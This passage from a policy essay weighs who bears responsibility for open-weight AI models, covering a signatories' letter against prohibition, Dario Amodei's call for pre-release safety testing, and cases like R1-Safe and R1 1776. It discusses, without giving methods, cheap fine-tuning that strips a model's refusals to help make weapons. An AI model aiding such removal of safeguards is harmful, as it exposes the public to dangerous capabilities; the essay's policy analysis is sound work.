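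The signatories accept that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they oppose prohibition. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outsiders can find and fix faults in open models, and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warn that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas.

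Anthropic didn't sign. Three days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He thinks open weights can carry more risk than closed ones because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply and nobody can withdraw the weights. He proposes mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with less capable ones exempt.

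Amodei also doubts that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years to make and distribute. He wants testing to settle such questions. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) describes his reply as subtly undermining the letter.

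Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, Hugging Face hosts open models, and Perplexity, another signatory, built R1 1776 from R1.

Amodei and the signatories largely agree on the facts about release but disagree about whether evidence of danger should come before or after it. Waiting for demonstrated harm makes sense for a product that its maker can recall, but by the time somebody demonstrates harm from published weights, the copies have spread too widely to recall. Amodei therefore has the better argument, at least for the most capable models. The signatories are right that outsiders can improve open models, as happened with RealSafe-R1 and STAR-1. But neither the letter nor the reply addresses who should answer when a third party's changes make a model worse.

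### How large a share

People who want the original developer to share responsibility usually argue from foresight. Thousands of models with their refusals removed are already online, and every developer that publishes weights knows that somebody will do the same to its model. The developer isn't the author of whatever that person does next, but it should decide whether to publish as if the refusals were already gone, and answer for H(B), the harmful ability that a cheap modification would expose.

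The developer's better knowledge of its model is a weaker reason to hold it accountable, because the developer can't foresee every change. That knowledge supports a duty to share information with those who modify the model, but not much liability for their choices.

A developer decides whether to release a model's weights, even though it can't control what others do with them afterward. DeepSeek, for example, chose to publish R1's weights. If a developer publishes a model that someone can modify for 20 cents so that it helps make a weapon, the loss of control is part of what the developer chose.

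The worry about deterring open release is more serious. If developers had to pay for anything anyone did with any copy, it would make sense for them to stop publishing weights, and universities, small companies and safety researchers would lose a great deal. But a duty to test before release, and to hold back a model that fails, has a limit the developer can see in advance. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both ran such tests voluntarily and still released their models. They can afford the tests, but a university publishing a small model perhaps can't, which is a good reason for an exemption like the one Amodei proposes.

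The hard part is choosing the budget B. SB 1047 in effect set it at $10 million, which is very demanding because a developer can't be sure what $10 million of hostile retraining would achieve without spending a similar amount. A budget of a few thousand dollars would be much easier to test against and would still cover most of the models now circulating with their safeguards removed. Someone who spends millions making a model dangerous has done most of the work and should carry most of the responsibility.

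### When the modifier adds restrictions

Most of this reasoning assumes that the modifier removes safeguards. Huawei and Zhejiang University added them, which leaves little case for holding DeepSeek partly accountable. R1-Safe gives attackers nothing they couldn't already get from R1, so H(B) is about the same. Precautions before release wouldn't have helped either. Hostile fine-tuning tests check for dangerous abilities, not refusals to discuss a protest, and neither filtering nor removable modules would stop a modifier from training in new refusals.

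DeepSeek could probably have foreseen that a Chinese company would tighten R1's political limits, because it helped draft the national standard that such a company has to meet. But it could have acted on this only by forbidding new restrictions in R1's licence, which would also have stopped RealSafe-R1.

The signatories' case for openness only partly fits R1-Safe. An outside party took a public model and tried to strengthen it, as the signatories hoped. But they also expect many teams to test and improve such models, and few outsiders are equipped to do that with R1-Safe. The testing Amodei proposes would cover hacking, biology and whether a model follows its developers' intentions, so a model that refused too many harmless questions could pass. He also leaves open in his reply whether a retrained copy of a tested model needs a new test.

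The scheme that Williams and colleagues sketch would do better, perhaps by accident. If the law covered R1, Huawei and the university would have to register because they knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards, and this requirement would apply whether the change strengthened or weakened them. They would then have to show that the retraining hadn't made the model unacceptably risky, for instance by publishing R1's score on disguised requests beside R1-Safe's 40 percent.

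That score would also show how much of the weakness came from DeepSeek's model and how much Huawei and the university have to explain.
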